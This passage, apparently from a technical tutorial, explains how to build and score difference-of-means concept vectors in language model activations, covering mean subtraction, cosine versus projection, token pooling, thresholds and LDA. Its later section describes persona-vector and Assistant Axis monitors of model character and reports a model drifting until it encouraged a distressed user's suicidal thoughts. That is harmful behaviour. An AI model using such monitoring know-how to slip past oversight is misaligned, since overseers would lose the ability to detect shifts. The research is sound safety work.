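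Wybitul and colleagues likewise measured both concept words and baseline words at the words' own tokens. They were studying early layers, where later tokens don't yet contain much information about the word, so a baseline from the last token would have been a poor match.

Subtracting a badly matched mean can make unrelated texts look alike. For example, the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Subtracting (0, 0, 3), which is perpendicular to both, gives (1, 0, -3) and (0, 1, -3), which have a cosine of 0.9. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, show that subtracting an average from pairs of sentences can create this false similarity. They instead remove each sentence's projection along the average. In the example, both projections are zero, so the activations and their cosine would not change.

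Noise in the neutral mean also makes concepts look more alike, as it does with any shared comparison mean. Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues (2011) studied this effect in brain imaging in *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations*. In brain imaging, each stimulus produces a pattern of activity with one number per voxel (a small volume of brain tissue), much like an activation. The researchers simulated patterns for three stimuli that shared a strong component. Subtracting a control condition's average pattern brought the correlations closer to their true values, but noise in that average added an artificial positive correlation.

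At the highest noise level Diedrichsen and colleagues consider, with five trials for each condition, including the control, the expected correlation is 0.40 for two unrelated patterns and 0.56 for two patterns with a true correlation of 0.8. They avoid these errors by estimating the variances and correlations directly in a statistical model.

Their paper also explains why activations for the concepts alone aren't enough to determine where zero similarity should lie. Joy and fear might have similar activations because of a shared background or because the two emotions are really similar. To tell which, a researcher needs a control condition or an assumption, such as that two particular concepts are unrelated.

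A corpus mean is useful when it is unclear what text without the concept would look like, as with Jorgensen and colleagues' fantasy stories. It approximates a neutral mean if each concept is rare in the corpus. In the earlier example, the cosine between the joy and fear vectors is -0.22 when each emotion appears in 10% of texts, but -0.6 when each appears in 25%.

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) compares contexts by their feature activations at layer 7, where every pair had a raw cosine above 0.999. It subtracts each feature's mean over a reference corpus, replaces positive values with 1 and all others with 0, and then takes the cosine. If 100 features are above average in one context, 400 in another and 60 in both, the score is 60/√(100 × 400) = 0.30. The method matched contexts correctly in 19 of 20 tests. It combines mean subtraction with conversion to 0s and 1s, so this result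 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from subtracting the mean.

### The same dispute in brain imaging

Brain researchers argued over subtracting the grand mean, the average pattern over all conditions, years before this became common in work on language models. They often compare patterns by correlation, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting each pattern's own average across voxels. Many also subtracted the grand mean first. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, objected that the grand mean contains part of each condition's own signal, so subtracting it removes more than the shared background.

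One simulation modeled responses to faces and houses in 100 voxels, with one dataset for even scanner runs and another for odd runs. The face patterns correlated at 0.7 between the two datasets. All other correlations were about 0.3 because every pattern shared a common background. The simulated brain region therefore responded reliably to faces but had no reliable pattern specific to houses.

Garrido and colleagues then subtracted the average of faces and houses within each dataset. Within a dataset, the two patterns became perfectly anti-correlated, as joy and fear do in the example. Between datasets, the correlations can be worked out from the simulated values:

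| Pair, between even and odd runs | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Faces with faces | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Houses with houses | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Faces with houses | 0.3 | -0.29 |

Faces and houses now seem equally reliable, because each centred pattern is the other with its sign reversed. The region also seems to respond to them in opposite ways, though the simulation contained no such opposition. House patterns are now more similar to each other than to face patterns, which was not true before centring.

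A researcher can still correctly conclude that the region distinguishes faces from houses, because the average correlation within a category is higher than the correlation between categories both before and after subtraction. Subtracting the mean undermines only claims about one category alone or about how similar two categories are.

Garrido and colleagues suggest working with the original data in most cases, with exceptions such as data in which all conditions are extremely highly correlated. Language model data often fit this exception, so skipping centring is rarely practical, but the warning about interpretation still applies.

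Lee and Kable (2018), in *Simple but robust improvement in multivoxel pattern classification*, found a clear benefit from centring for a different purpose, classifying single trials. Estimated activity drifts up or down from one scanner run to the next, so a boundary learned from some runs may be in the wrong place for another. To correct for this, they subtracted each run's average from every trial in that run.

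They tested centring on 14 people who saw plain and mirror-reversed words, training a classifier on all but one run and testing it on the remaining run. With one standard way of estimating each trial's activity, centring raised accuracy by a median of 3.59 percentage points. With another, the median gain was 2.74 points, which was not statistically significant. The classifier's accuracy fell for some people.

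Centring within runs can do harm when the runs contain different proportions of each category, for example when one run is 80% type A trials and another is 20%. In Lee and Kable's simulations, type A trials had an average activity of 3 and type B trials an average of 5.

| Run | Run average | Type A after centring | Type B after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% type A | 3.4 | -0.4 | 1.6 |
| 20% type A | 4.6 | -1.6 | 0.4 |

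The midpoint between the two types in the first run is 0.6. In the second run, a typical type B trial is at 0.4, so a classifier with its boundary at 0.6 would label it as type A. Without centring, a boundary at 4 would have worked for both runs. Centring each new batch of texts on its own average would cause the same problem. If most of the batch is sad, the subtraction removes much of the sadness. A mean saved from the training texts is safer unless the offset has changed.

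These two papers are consistent with each other, because centring can help a classifier by lining up data from different runs and still make the correlations between categories hard to interpret.

### Separate means for languages, images and prompts

Like scanner runs, languages can each have their own offset. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) measured these offsets in a Meta translation model, using words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. It describes each word's activation as the sum of an overall mean, a concept part, a language part and a remainder. For words presented alone, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variance, the language for 25.7% and the remainder for 29.6%.

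To test whether words cluster by meaning, Mathewson divided the average distance (1 minus the cosine) between concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. Shuffling the concept labels gives a ratio of 1.01.

| Mean subtracted | Ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1.15 |
| One mean for all languages | 1.76 |
| Separate mean for each language | 2.46 |

The centred averages for the 101 concepts sum to zero, so their average cosine is near -0.01 and the numerator of this ratio is about 1.01 in both centred cases. The difference between 1.76 and 2.46 therefore comes entirely from the denominator, the distance between translations of the same concept, which was 0.574 with one mean and 0.411 with separate means.

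Separate means helped less when Mathewson put each word into the same English sentence. Language then accounted for only 3.8% of the variance, and the ratio rose from 2.25 to 2.69. Measuring how much variance the groups account for can help in deciding whether to subtract separate means. A translation model may also align languages more closely than a general language model does.

Every concept in Mathewson's study appears in every language, so each language's mean contains the same mix of concepts. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) has a similar balance because it compares activations for the same numerical answers in two languages, after subtracting each language's mean across answers. Unbalanced groups would cause the same problem as unequal runs. If most of the English texts are sad and most of the Hausa texts are not, the English mean includes more sadness, and subtracting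 it removes part of the concept. *SHIFT* (2026) uses separate language means as a baseline for multilingual search, where balance is harder to ensure because the documents in each language may cover different subjects.

The groups can also be kinds of prompt. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the angles between concepts to predict which combinations a language model would get wrong, such as a given fact requested in a given language. The activations clustered by prompt type and task, so the raw angles mostly reflected those clusters. Subtracting each cluster's mean made the angles more comparable and improved the predictions.

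Subtracting a separate mean from each group removes the difference between groups, so it is the wrong choice when studying that difference. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that produce both text and images represent happiness in the same place for both. They subtracted one mean from everything, the midpoint between the average text activation and the average image activation. The midpoint weights the two groups equally, however many examples each contains.

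They first rescaled every activation to length one. In one of their models, Emu3.5, text activations are about 19 times as long as image activations. If the text average is (19, 0) and the image average is (0, 1), their midpoint is (9.5, 0.5), and subtracting it from the image average gives (-9.5, 0.5). Nearly all of that result comes from the text average with its sign reversed, so without the rescaling, differences between images would barely affect the cosine.

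In another model, UniAR, the average cosines between random activations at the middle layers were:

| Pair | Raw | Rescaled and centred |
|---|---|---|
| Text and text | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Image and image | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Image and text | 0.65 | -0.17 |

The three numbers in the last column are nearly the same size because centring on a midpoint makes the two group averages exact opposites. Pairs from the same group therefore have a positive average similarity, and mixed pairs have a negative average of the same size. The mixed-pair average of -0.17 shows that text and images occupy different regions, but not that they have opposite meanings.

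The cosine between the average happy image and the average happy sentence was -0.34 after centring, which is hard to interpret for the same reason. Distances are clearer, because subtracting a single mean doesn't change them. The average happy image was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. The happy-minus-sad vectors from text and from images had a cosine of 0.47, far above the ±0.03 expected by chance. That comparison needed no centring, because subtracting sad from happy within text or within images already cancels the offset. UniAR therefore stores happy text and happy images far apart, but the change from sad to happy is partly the same in both.

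A better overall score after centring can also be misleading. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether Mistral-7B arranges demographic groups in the way their real opinions differ. The study covered 169 groups of six types, such as age combined with political party. Robbani compared the cosine distances between groups in the model with the distances between their answers in Pew Research Center surveys, using rank correlation. At layer 17, subtracting the average of all 169 groups had these effects:

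| Groups compared | Correlation, raw | Correlation, centred |
|---|---|---|
| All types pooled | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

The pooled correlation rose by more than half, but the correlation fell within all three types Robbani checked. Robbani concluded that centring made distances in different types more comparable in scale but didn't improve the arrangement of groups within a type, and decided not to use it. The falls are modest, and the race and religion figures are close to zero with or without centring, so this isn't strong evidence that centring does harm. It does show that a pooled gain can come entirely from differences between types. Subtracting a separate mean for each type would more directly remove the offset that the type's wording creates.

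### A rule for each purpose

The right mean depends on what the researcher wants to compare. A conclusion that relies on a negative cosine between two concepts should also hold when the researcher subtracts a neutral mean instead.

| Purpose | Mean to subtract | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Telling apart the concepts on a fixed list | Grand mean | Count near-synonyms once, and recompute every vector if the list changes |
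| Judging whether two concepts are similar, unrelated or opposite | Neutral mean | Use many neutral texts, with the same format and token positions |
| Describing a kind of text that has no obvious opposite | Corpus mean | Check that the concept is rare in the corpus |
| Comparing a concept across languages, or across text and images | Separate mean for each group | Use the same mix of concepts in every group |
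| Measuring how far apart the groups are | One mean, with each group weighted equally | Rely on distances, not on the sign of the cosine |
| Comparing two difference-of-means vectors | None | Check that each difference was taken within one group |

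## Scoring a new text and deciding which concept is present

To score a new text, the researcher runs the model on it once, records the activation at the layer and token positions used to build the concept vectors, and compares it with each vector. To turn these scores into a label, the researcher also has to decide which mean to subtract from the new activation, how to combine the scores of many tokens, and how high a score must be for a concept to count as present.

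### Centring the new activation

The new text's activation needs the same mean subtracted from it as the concept vectors. In the joy and fear example, the vectors measured from the neutral mean (10, 0, 0) are (0, 2, 0) for joy and (0, 0, 2) for fear. Suppose a new text that is mostly joyful, with a trace of fear, has the activation (10, 1.5, 0.2).

| Comparison | Cosine with joy | Cosine with fear |
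|---|---|---|
| Raw activation, centred concept vectors | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Centred activation (0, 1.5, 0.2), centred concept vectors | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Raw activation, raw class averages (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2) | 0.999 | 0.973 |

Joy scores higher in every row, but only the second row's scores are easy to interpret. In the first row, the offset makes up nearly all of the activation's length, so dividing by that length shrinks both scores. In the third, the offset matches both class averages, so both scores are close to 1.

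Skipping the subtraction can also change how texts rank. A second text with the activation (10, 3, 3) has strong joy and equally strong fear. Its raw cosine with joy is 0.28, higher than the first text's 0.15, but its centred cosine is 0.71, lower than the first text's 0.99. When the offset is large, all raw activations have about the same length, so the raw cosine ranks texts by how much joy they contain. The centred cosine ranks them by what share of their deviation from neutral text is joy.

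These concept vectors are perpendicular to the offset. Real ones usually aren't, and the offset can then change which concept wins. If an activation is the mean m plus a deviation x, its dot product with a concept vector v is

(m + x) · v = m · v + x · v

The term m · v is the same for every text but differs between concepts, so raw dot products can be used to compare many texts on one concept but are unreliable for choosing between concepts.

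Any prompt wrapped around the text also affects its activation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* tried seven versions of a fixed prompt around each sentence, using the same version to build the vectors and to score new sentences. Accuracy on governance content varied by 7 to 9 percentage points, and prompts that defined the concept did better than the bare sentence or a short question. These vectors came from a more complex method than difference of means, but difference-of-means vectors need the same precaution. New texts should be wrapped in the same prompt as the texts used to compute the vectors and the global mean.

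### Dot product, projection or cosine

Of the three scores, only the dot product depends on the concept vector's length. This doesn't matter with only one concept, because the length multiplies every text's score by the same number. With several concepts, dot products tend to be higher for longer vectors. The 500 concept vectors that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* computed in Gemma3-27B had an average length of 4,664, with a standard deviation of 982. A vector one standard deviation above the average is 53% longer than one a standard deviation below it, so a text with the same cosine with both has a 53% higher dot product with the longer vector. Some of that extra length may be noise, which lengthens vectors built from few texts.

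Cosine also ignores the activation's length, which is useful when scale varies for irrelevant reasons, as it does between layers or between text and images. But this loses any information about intensity that the length contains. If a mildly pleased text deviates from neutral by (0, 1, 0) and an ecstatic one by (0, 4, 0), both have a cosine of 1 with joy, but their projections onto the joy direction are 1 and 4.

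Cosine also falls when a text's vector has larger components in directions unrelated to the concept. Suppose a text has 4 units of joy, and its topic and style add 20 units orthogonal to joy. Its cosine with joy is 4/√(16 + 400) = 0.20. If the topic and style add 40 units instead, the cosine falls to 0.10, though the projection stays at 4. This is why cosines on real texts tend to be far below the 0.99 of the small example. Projection is suited to measuring how much of a concept is present, and cosine to judging which concept dominates.

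An older objection to cosine comes from research on recommendation systems. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied models that represent each user and each item as a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product of the two. Multiplying one number in every user vector by 10 and dividing the matching number in every item vector by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it can completely change the cosines between items. Take a user at (3, 2), item A at (1, 1) and item B at (1, -1):

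| Version of the same model | User | Item A | Item B | Predictions for A and B | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, -1) | 5 and 1 | 0 |
| Second number rescaled | (3, 20) | (1, 0.1) | (1, -0.1) | 5 and 1 | 0.98 |
| First number rescaled | (30, 2) | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, -1) | 5 and 1 | -0.98 |

Whether a trained model's scaling is arbitrary depends on the penalty that training uses to keep the numbers small. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. One applies to the product of the user and item parts and leaves the scaling arbitrary. In an extreme case, one valid scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. The other applies to each part separately and gives unique cosines, but they aren't guaranteed to match similarity of meaning.

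They proved these results only for linear models and expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems. A transformer probably has less freedom to rescale individual dimensions. Each layer rescales the whole activation to a standard length before using it, so stretching a single dimension would change what the layer computes. Cosine similarity can still mislead, because training doesn't set the scale of each dimension to reflect its importance for meaning. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes checking each text encoder's anisotropy before relying on cosine.

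### When the highest cosine is also the nearest class average

Choosing the concept with the highest cosine seems equivalent to choosing the concept whose average activation is closest to the new text, but the two rules can disagree. Let x be the centred activation and v the centred average for one concept. The squared distance between them is

|x - v|² = |x|² + |v|² - 2(x · v)

The first term is the same for every concept, so the nearest average is the one with the highest value of x · v - |v|²/2. If all the concept vectors have the same length, |v|²/2 is also the same for every concept, so the nearest average also has the highest dot product and the highest cosine. Distance, dot product and cosine therefore always pick the same concept if the researcher subtracts the same mean from the new activation as from the concept averages and the concept vectors have equal lengths.

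Suppose the vector is (1, 0) for annoyance and (4, 1) for fury, and a new text has the centred activation (1.6, 0.4).

| Concept | Cosine | Distance | x · v - \|v\|²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance (1, 0) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| Fury (4, 1) | 1.00 | 2.47 | -1.7 |

A text's vector can point in exactly the same direction as the fury vector but lie much closer to the annoyance vector. Cosine similarity would match this text to fury, as a weak instance of it, while distance would match it to annoyance because distance also takes intensity into account. Distance is the better rule when concepts differ mainly in strength, but cosine is safer when they differ in kind, because a text that only hints at a concept still points in roughly the right direction.

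If the researcher rescales every concept vector to length one, the concept with the highest dot product also has the highest cosine, because dividing by the new activation's length doesn't change the order of the concepts. The choice between dot product and cosine then affects only thresholds and comparisons between texts.

### From token scores to a text score

Scoring each token of a 200-token passage gives 200 scores per concept. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) gives formulas for the common ways of combining them. The table applies these formulas to ten token scores: 0, 0, 1, 6, 5, 1, 0, -1, 0, 0.

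| Rule | Text score |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0 |
| Average of all tokens | 1.2 |
| Highest average over any three tokens in a row | 4 |
| Softmax: an average that gives high scores exponentially more weight | 5.6 |
| Maximum | 6 |

Averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation for dot products and projections, but not for cosines, because a cosine divides each token's dot product by the length of that token's activation. Taking the maximum token score also differs from the max pooling that Agarwal tested, which takes the largest activation value in each dimension before comparing the result with a concept.

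The best evidence for using the maximum comes from *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025). They scored every token or image patch by its dot product with a concept vector. Most tokens that human annotators had labelled as containing a concept scored no higher than tokens without it. In one image dataset, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the labelled patches scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without the concept. But most images with the concept had at least one patch above that level.

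Their rule therefore labels a concept as present if any token exceeds a threshold. They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really contain the concept) and recall (the share of texts with the concept that get flagged). For each rule based on vectors, they chose the layer and threshold with the best F1 on a validation set. The results for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on three text datasets were:

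| Dataset | Last token | Average | Best alternative to the maximum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

On three image datasets, the maximum beat the best alternative by 0.06 to 0.14. The alternatives included asking the model directly whether the concept was present. These figures are for trained linear classifiers, but Goldberg and colleagues report similar gains for other kinds of vector, including plain class averages.

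Detection worked best for most concepts when only the highest-scoring 5 to 10% of the tokens labelled as containing the concept were above the threshold. With a lower threshold, too many tokens from texts without the concept also scored above it. A fixed setting of 10% beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets, so the threshold doesn't need careful tuning.

The paper attributes these few very high scores to some attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, that both detect a concept and add more of it. Such a head adds to each token's score a weighted average of all the tokens' scores. The weights favour high-scoring tokens, and more strongly when the receiving token's own score is high. For example, seven of ten tokens might score 0 and the others 1, 2 and 3. If the weight for each pair of tokens is proportional to e raised to 0.2 times the product of their scores,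 one step changes 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0.60, 1.84, 3.13 and 4.46. The gaps between neighbouring scores grow from 1 to 1.24, 1.29 and 1.33, with the largest increase between the two highest scores.

If the step repeats often enough, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the high scores become relatively equal again. Goldberg and colleagues found heads of this kind for every concept in every model they studied. Disabling these heads narrowed the gap between the highest scores and the rest more than disabling random heads did. The theory doesn't explain why the scores start out uneven.

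Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest the opposite. The maximum did worse than the last token when the vectors were built from last tokens, and it was never better when they were built from averaged activations. They did not test vectors fitted to individual tokens from all positions. The kind of concept probably matters too. A dog occupies part of a picture, and an essay's main claim may take up one sentence, but the truth of an answer depends on the whole answer.

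The maximum token score also rises with text length. If token scores in ordinary text were independent and normally distributed, a threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the mean would produce a false alarm in 1% of 100-token texts but 63% of 10,000-token texts. Scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real increase is smaller, but a threshold chosen on short texts still produces more false alarms on long ones. Averaging has the opposite problem, because a few relevant sentences barely change the average of a long document.

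Kramár and colleagues faced both problems in their probes for Gemini. They found that softmax weighting raised too many false alarms on long inputs, so they replaced it with either a maximum or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. The averaging makes a single odd token less likely to trigger an alarm.

Averaging over tokens works better for measuring how much of a text is about a concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* assembled ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences about an environmental, social or governance topic. The rank correlation between a trained probe's score and the number of relevant sentences was 0.82 to 0.93 when the probe averaged over tokens, and 0.61 to 0.89 when it used whichever rule had detected the concept most accurately. A researcher who wants to know both whether a concept occurs and how much of the text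 is about it can compute the maximum and the average from the same token scores.

### Thresholds and "none of these"

Choosing the concept with the highest score assigns a concept to every text, even when none is present. If all the concepts are emotions, this method will label a tax form with an emotion. The researcher therefore needs a way to return "none of these", which requires knowing what scores ordinary texts get.

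Concepts differ in this respect, even with centred inputs and cosine scores. One vector may have a cosine near 0.05 with most texts, while another varies widely around zero. Standardising puts them on a common scale:

z = (score - average score on ordinary texts) ÷ (standard deviation of scores on ordinary texts)

| Concept | Cosine for the new text | Average on ordinary texts | Standard deviation | z |
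|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 3.0 |
| Fear | 0.20 | -0.02 | 0.10 | 2.2 |

Fear has the higher cosine, but the joy score is more unusual. With dot products or projections, standardising also makes centring unnecessary, because the constant m · v appears in both the new score and the average on ordinary texts, so it cancels.

A simple rule is to return the concept with the highest z if it exceeds a threshold, and "none of these" otherwise. If a text can contain several concepts, the rule can return every concept above the threshold. The threshold has to rise with the number of concepts, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If scores on ordinary texts follow a bell curve, a single concept exceeds z = 3 in 0.13% of them. With 171 independent concepts, at least one would exceed it in 21% of ordinary texts, and lowering that to 1% would require a threshold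 of about 3.85. Scores for related emotions aren't independent, so it is better to record the highest z for each ordinary text and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those maximums.

The ordinary texts should resemble the texts to be scored. If a monitor for customer emails were standardised on encyclopedia articles, every email would look unusual. The ordinary texts should also rarely contain the concept. If many of them are joyful, they raise the average and standard deviation for joy, and joyful new texts get lower z scores.

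With labelled examples, the researcher can instead choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy or F1 on a validation set, as in a layer sweep. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* fitted each threshold on 500 validation sentences and applied it unchanged to 500 test sentences. Choosing the threshold on the test sentences instead raised accuracy by 0.013 on average and 0.038 in the worst case, and F1 by 0.021 on average and 0.252 in the worst case. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) reports F1 with thresholds chosen on the test labels and describes the result as an upper limit on what a threshold fixed in advance could achieve. Published F1 scores are therefore hard to compare unless the papers explain how the thresholds were chosen.

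### How high a cosine is by chance

Zeng and colleagues use 1/√d, the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions in d dimensions, as their baseline and count a cosine as above chance if it exceeds twice that value. For Gemma3-27B, which has 5,376 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.014 and the cut-off 0.027.

Cosines between pairs of the 500 concept vectors from that model averaged 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281, about 20 times the theoretical figure for random directions. Random directions would have cosines this spread out in a space of only about 13 dimensions. If the cosines roughly follow a bell curve, about half of all pairs would pass the 2/√d test, even though the list includes words as unrelated as "garlic" and "irony".

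Part of the 0.281 comes from pairs that are related in meaning. But the direction that seems to reflect certainty accounts for 18.4% of the variation among these vectors, which alone would produce cosines with a typical size of 0.18.

The formula 1/√d is correct for directions drawn at random, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets out for directions in the space of a model's parameters. It describes how often a random arrow would reach a given cosine. A researcher usually wants to know how often an unrelated concept would, and has to measure that. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a direction with three kinds of random alternative:

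| Random alternative | How to make it | What it keeps from the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Any direction | Draw each number from a bell curve | Only the length |
| Main directions of variation | Mix the activations' top eight principal components at random | The part of the space where activations vary most |
| Random signs | Flip the sign of each matched pair's difference at random, then average | The texts, the pairs and the way of averaging |

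The random signs are meant to remove the concept and keep everything else, but they rarely balance exactly, so a little of the concept remains in the average. Because cosine ignores length, even a small remainder matters if the noise has also averaged out. The resulting vector typically aligns with the real one, in either direction, about as closely as a single pair's difference does. Using more pairs doesn't help, because the remainder and the noise shrink at the same rate. *SteerCheck* measures this overlap and notes that it doesn't by itself invalidate the statistical test.

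*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares its scores with those from shuffled labels or pseudo-concepts and adds confidence intervals. For a readout, the most direct comparison is with the cosines between the concept vector and a few thousand ordinary texts. If 5% of those texts have a cosine above 0.12, a new text at 0.10 is unremarkable, even if 0.10 is far above 1/√d. Researchers can judge the cosine between two concept vectors by comparing it with cosines between vectors built the same way for unrelated concepts.

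### Rare concepts and false alarms

A readout can separate texts with a concept from texts without it well and still be wrong about most of the texts it flags when the concept is rare. Suppose a readout has an AUROC of 0.94, and the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. Their centres are then 2.2 standard deviations apart. To catch 90% of the texts with the concept, the threshold has to be 0.92 standard deviations above the average score of texts without it, and 18% of the texts without the concept also score above that threshold.

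If 1% of 10,000 texts contain the concept, the readout flags 90 of the 100 that do and about 1,780 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of the roughly 1,870 flagged texts contain the concept, so precision is about 5%. In a test set with equal numbers of texts with and without the concept, the same readout at the same threshold would have a precision of 83%.

AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the proportions of the two kinds of text. It is therefore useful for comparing vectors, but it doesn't measure how a monitor will perform when the concept is rare. Average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, does depend on the proportions. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* points out that its chance level equals the share of positive examples, so values from different test sets aren't comparable.

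Raising the threshold trades recall for precision. With 1% of texts containing the concept:

| AUROC | Recall | Texts without the concept that get flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 90% | 18% | 5% |
| 0.94 | 50% | 1.4% | 27% |
| 0.94 | 20% | 0.12% | 63% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 2.2% | 29% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.10% | 90% |

The rows with low false alarm rates depend on the ends of the bell curves, where real scores often don't fit the curves. The false alarm rate therefore needs to be measured directly, and estimating a rate near 0.1% takes many thousands of ordinary texts.

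Flagging texts with 5% precision can still be useful if something more accurate checks the flagged texts. In this example, a human reviewer or a stronger model would read 1,870 texts instead of 10,000 and still see 90 of the 100 that contain the concept. But using the number of flagged texts to estimate how common the concept is would give 19% of the collection, when the true figure is 1%.

### Persona vectors as a monitor

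Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply this kind of scoring to a model's character. Each vector represents a trait, and an automated procedure builds it from a plain-language description of that trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the monitor projects the activation onto the vector once the model has processed the whole prompt. The monitor can therefore flag a shift in character before the model writes anything.

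Projection suits monitoring because it preserves intensity, and the offset does no harm when the monitor follows a single trait. Projection can also screen training data by measuring how far the activations for each example differ from the base model's along a trait's vector. Examples with a large difference are likely to shift the model's character, and language-model filters miss some of them.

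*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested whether the projection reflects the strength of a trait. A language model wrote system prompts expressing each trait at five levels, with five prompts per level. Scores rose roughly linearly with the level for most traits, but the relationship was notably weak for hallucination. This is only modest evidence that the scores measure degree, because the test used just 25 prompts per trait, all written by a model. The weak result for hallucination also suggests that each trait needs its own check.

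In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from prompts to whole conversations. They had three models play 275 characters, such as a bard, a ghost and a consultant, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each response. Their axis is the average activation for the model's usual assistant behaviour minus the average across the characters it played fully. To monitor a conversation, they projected each token of the model's replies onto the axis and averaged the projections within each turn.

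Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and requests to reflect on the model's own workings moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Whenever the projection left its normal range, Lu and colleagues reset it to the edge of that range, which reduced harmful and bizarre replies without lowering the models' capabilities.

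The normal range in that method is a threshold measured on ordinary conversations. The threshold is necessary because character is only a small part of an activation. In nearly 19,000 replies from real chats, the main directions of variation among the characters accounted for 19 to 34% of the variation in activations. The researchers think much of the rest reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

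## Adjusting for how activations vary, and comparison with trained probes

A difference of means measures how far apart two classes are on average, but not how much activations vary within each class. If activations vary widely along some directions for reasons unrelated to the concept, a classifier does better by giving those directions less weight. Trained probes learn such weights from labelled texts, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) computes them with a formula. This adjustment often improves detection, but the adjusted direction usually steers the model less well and no longer shows how activations change with the concept.

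### When the plain difference is the best linear classifier

Suppose the average activations of two classes differ by (1, 1). Within each class, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 9 for the first and 1 for the second. The plain difference of means scores a text by adding its two numbers, so most of the variation in the scores comes from the less reliable first number. Dividing each entry of the difference by the variance of the corresponding number gives (1/9, 1), so the score depends mainly on the second number.

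| Direction | Distance between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference (1, 1) | 2 | 3.16 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Adjusted difference (1/9, 1) | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Second number only (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

The separation is the distance divided by the standard deviation. Ignoring the first number works almost as well as weighting it correctly, so most of the gain comes from removing noise.

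In real activations, the numbers also vary together. The covariance matrix, written Σ, is a table that holds the variance of each dimension and a measure of how each pair of dimensions varies together. For LDA, the researcher computes it after subtracting each class's own mean, so that it describes only the variation within classes. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* sets out, the LDA direction is

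w = Σ⁻¹(m⁺ - m⁻)

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. With independent dimensions, this amounts to dividing by the variances, as in the example. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, no other score of any kind has a higher AUROC.

The plain difference is therefore the best linear classifier when activations vary equally in all directions, or when the difference lies exactly along one of the main axes of variation. If the class averages in the example differed by (1, 0), dividing by the variances would give (1/9, 0), which points the same way. If the two classes have different covariances, the best boundary is usually curved, and neither method finds it.

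Whitening the activations before computing the difference of means gives the same scores as LDA. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. In the example, dividing the first number by its standard deviation of 3 turns the difference into (1/3, 1). The score of a text (x, y) is then (x/3) × (1/3) + y = x/9 + y, as with LDA.

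Whitening also stops one high-variance dimension from dominating every cosine, which centring does not do. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions, two unrelated texts had a cosine of 0.50 because both were at +10 in a dimension with a standard deviation of 10. After whitening, both are at +1 in that dimension, and their cosine is about 0.01.

### Why the covariance needs shrinkage

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and researchers often have only a few hundred or thousand texts. With 1,000 texts per class, the deviations from the two class means span at most 1,998 dimensions. In the other 2,098, the estimated variance is zero simply because there are too few texts, so the matrix has no inverse. A method that used this estimate without correction would put all its weight on those 2,098 dimensions.

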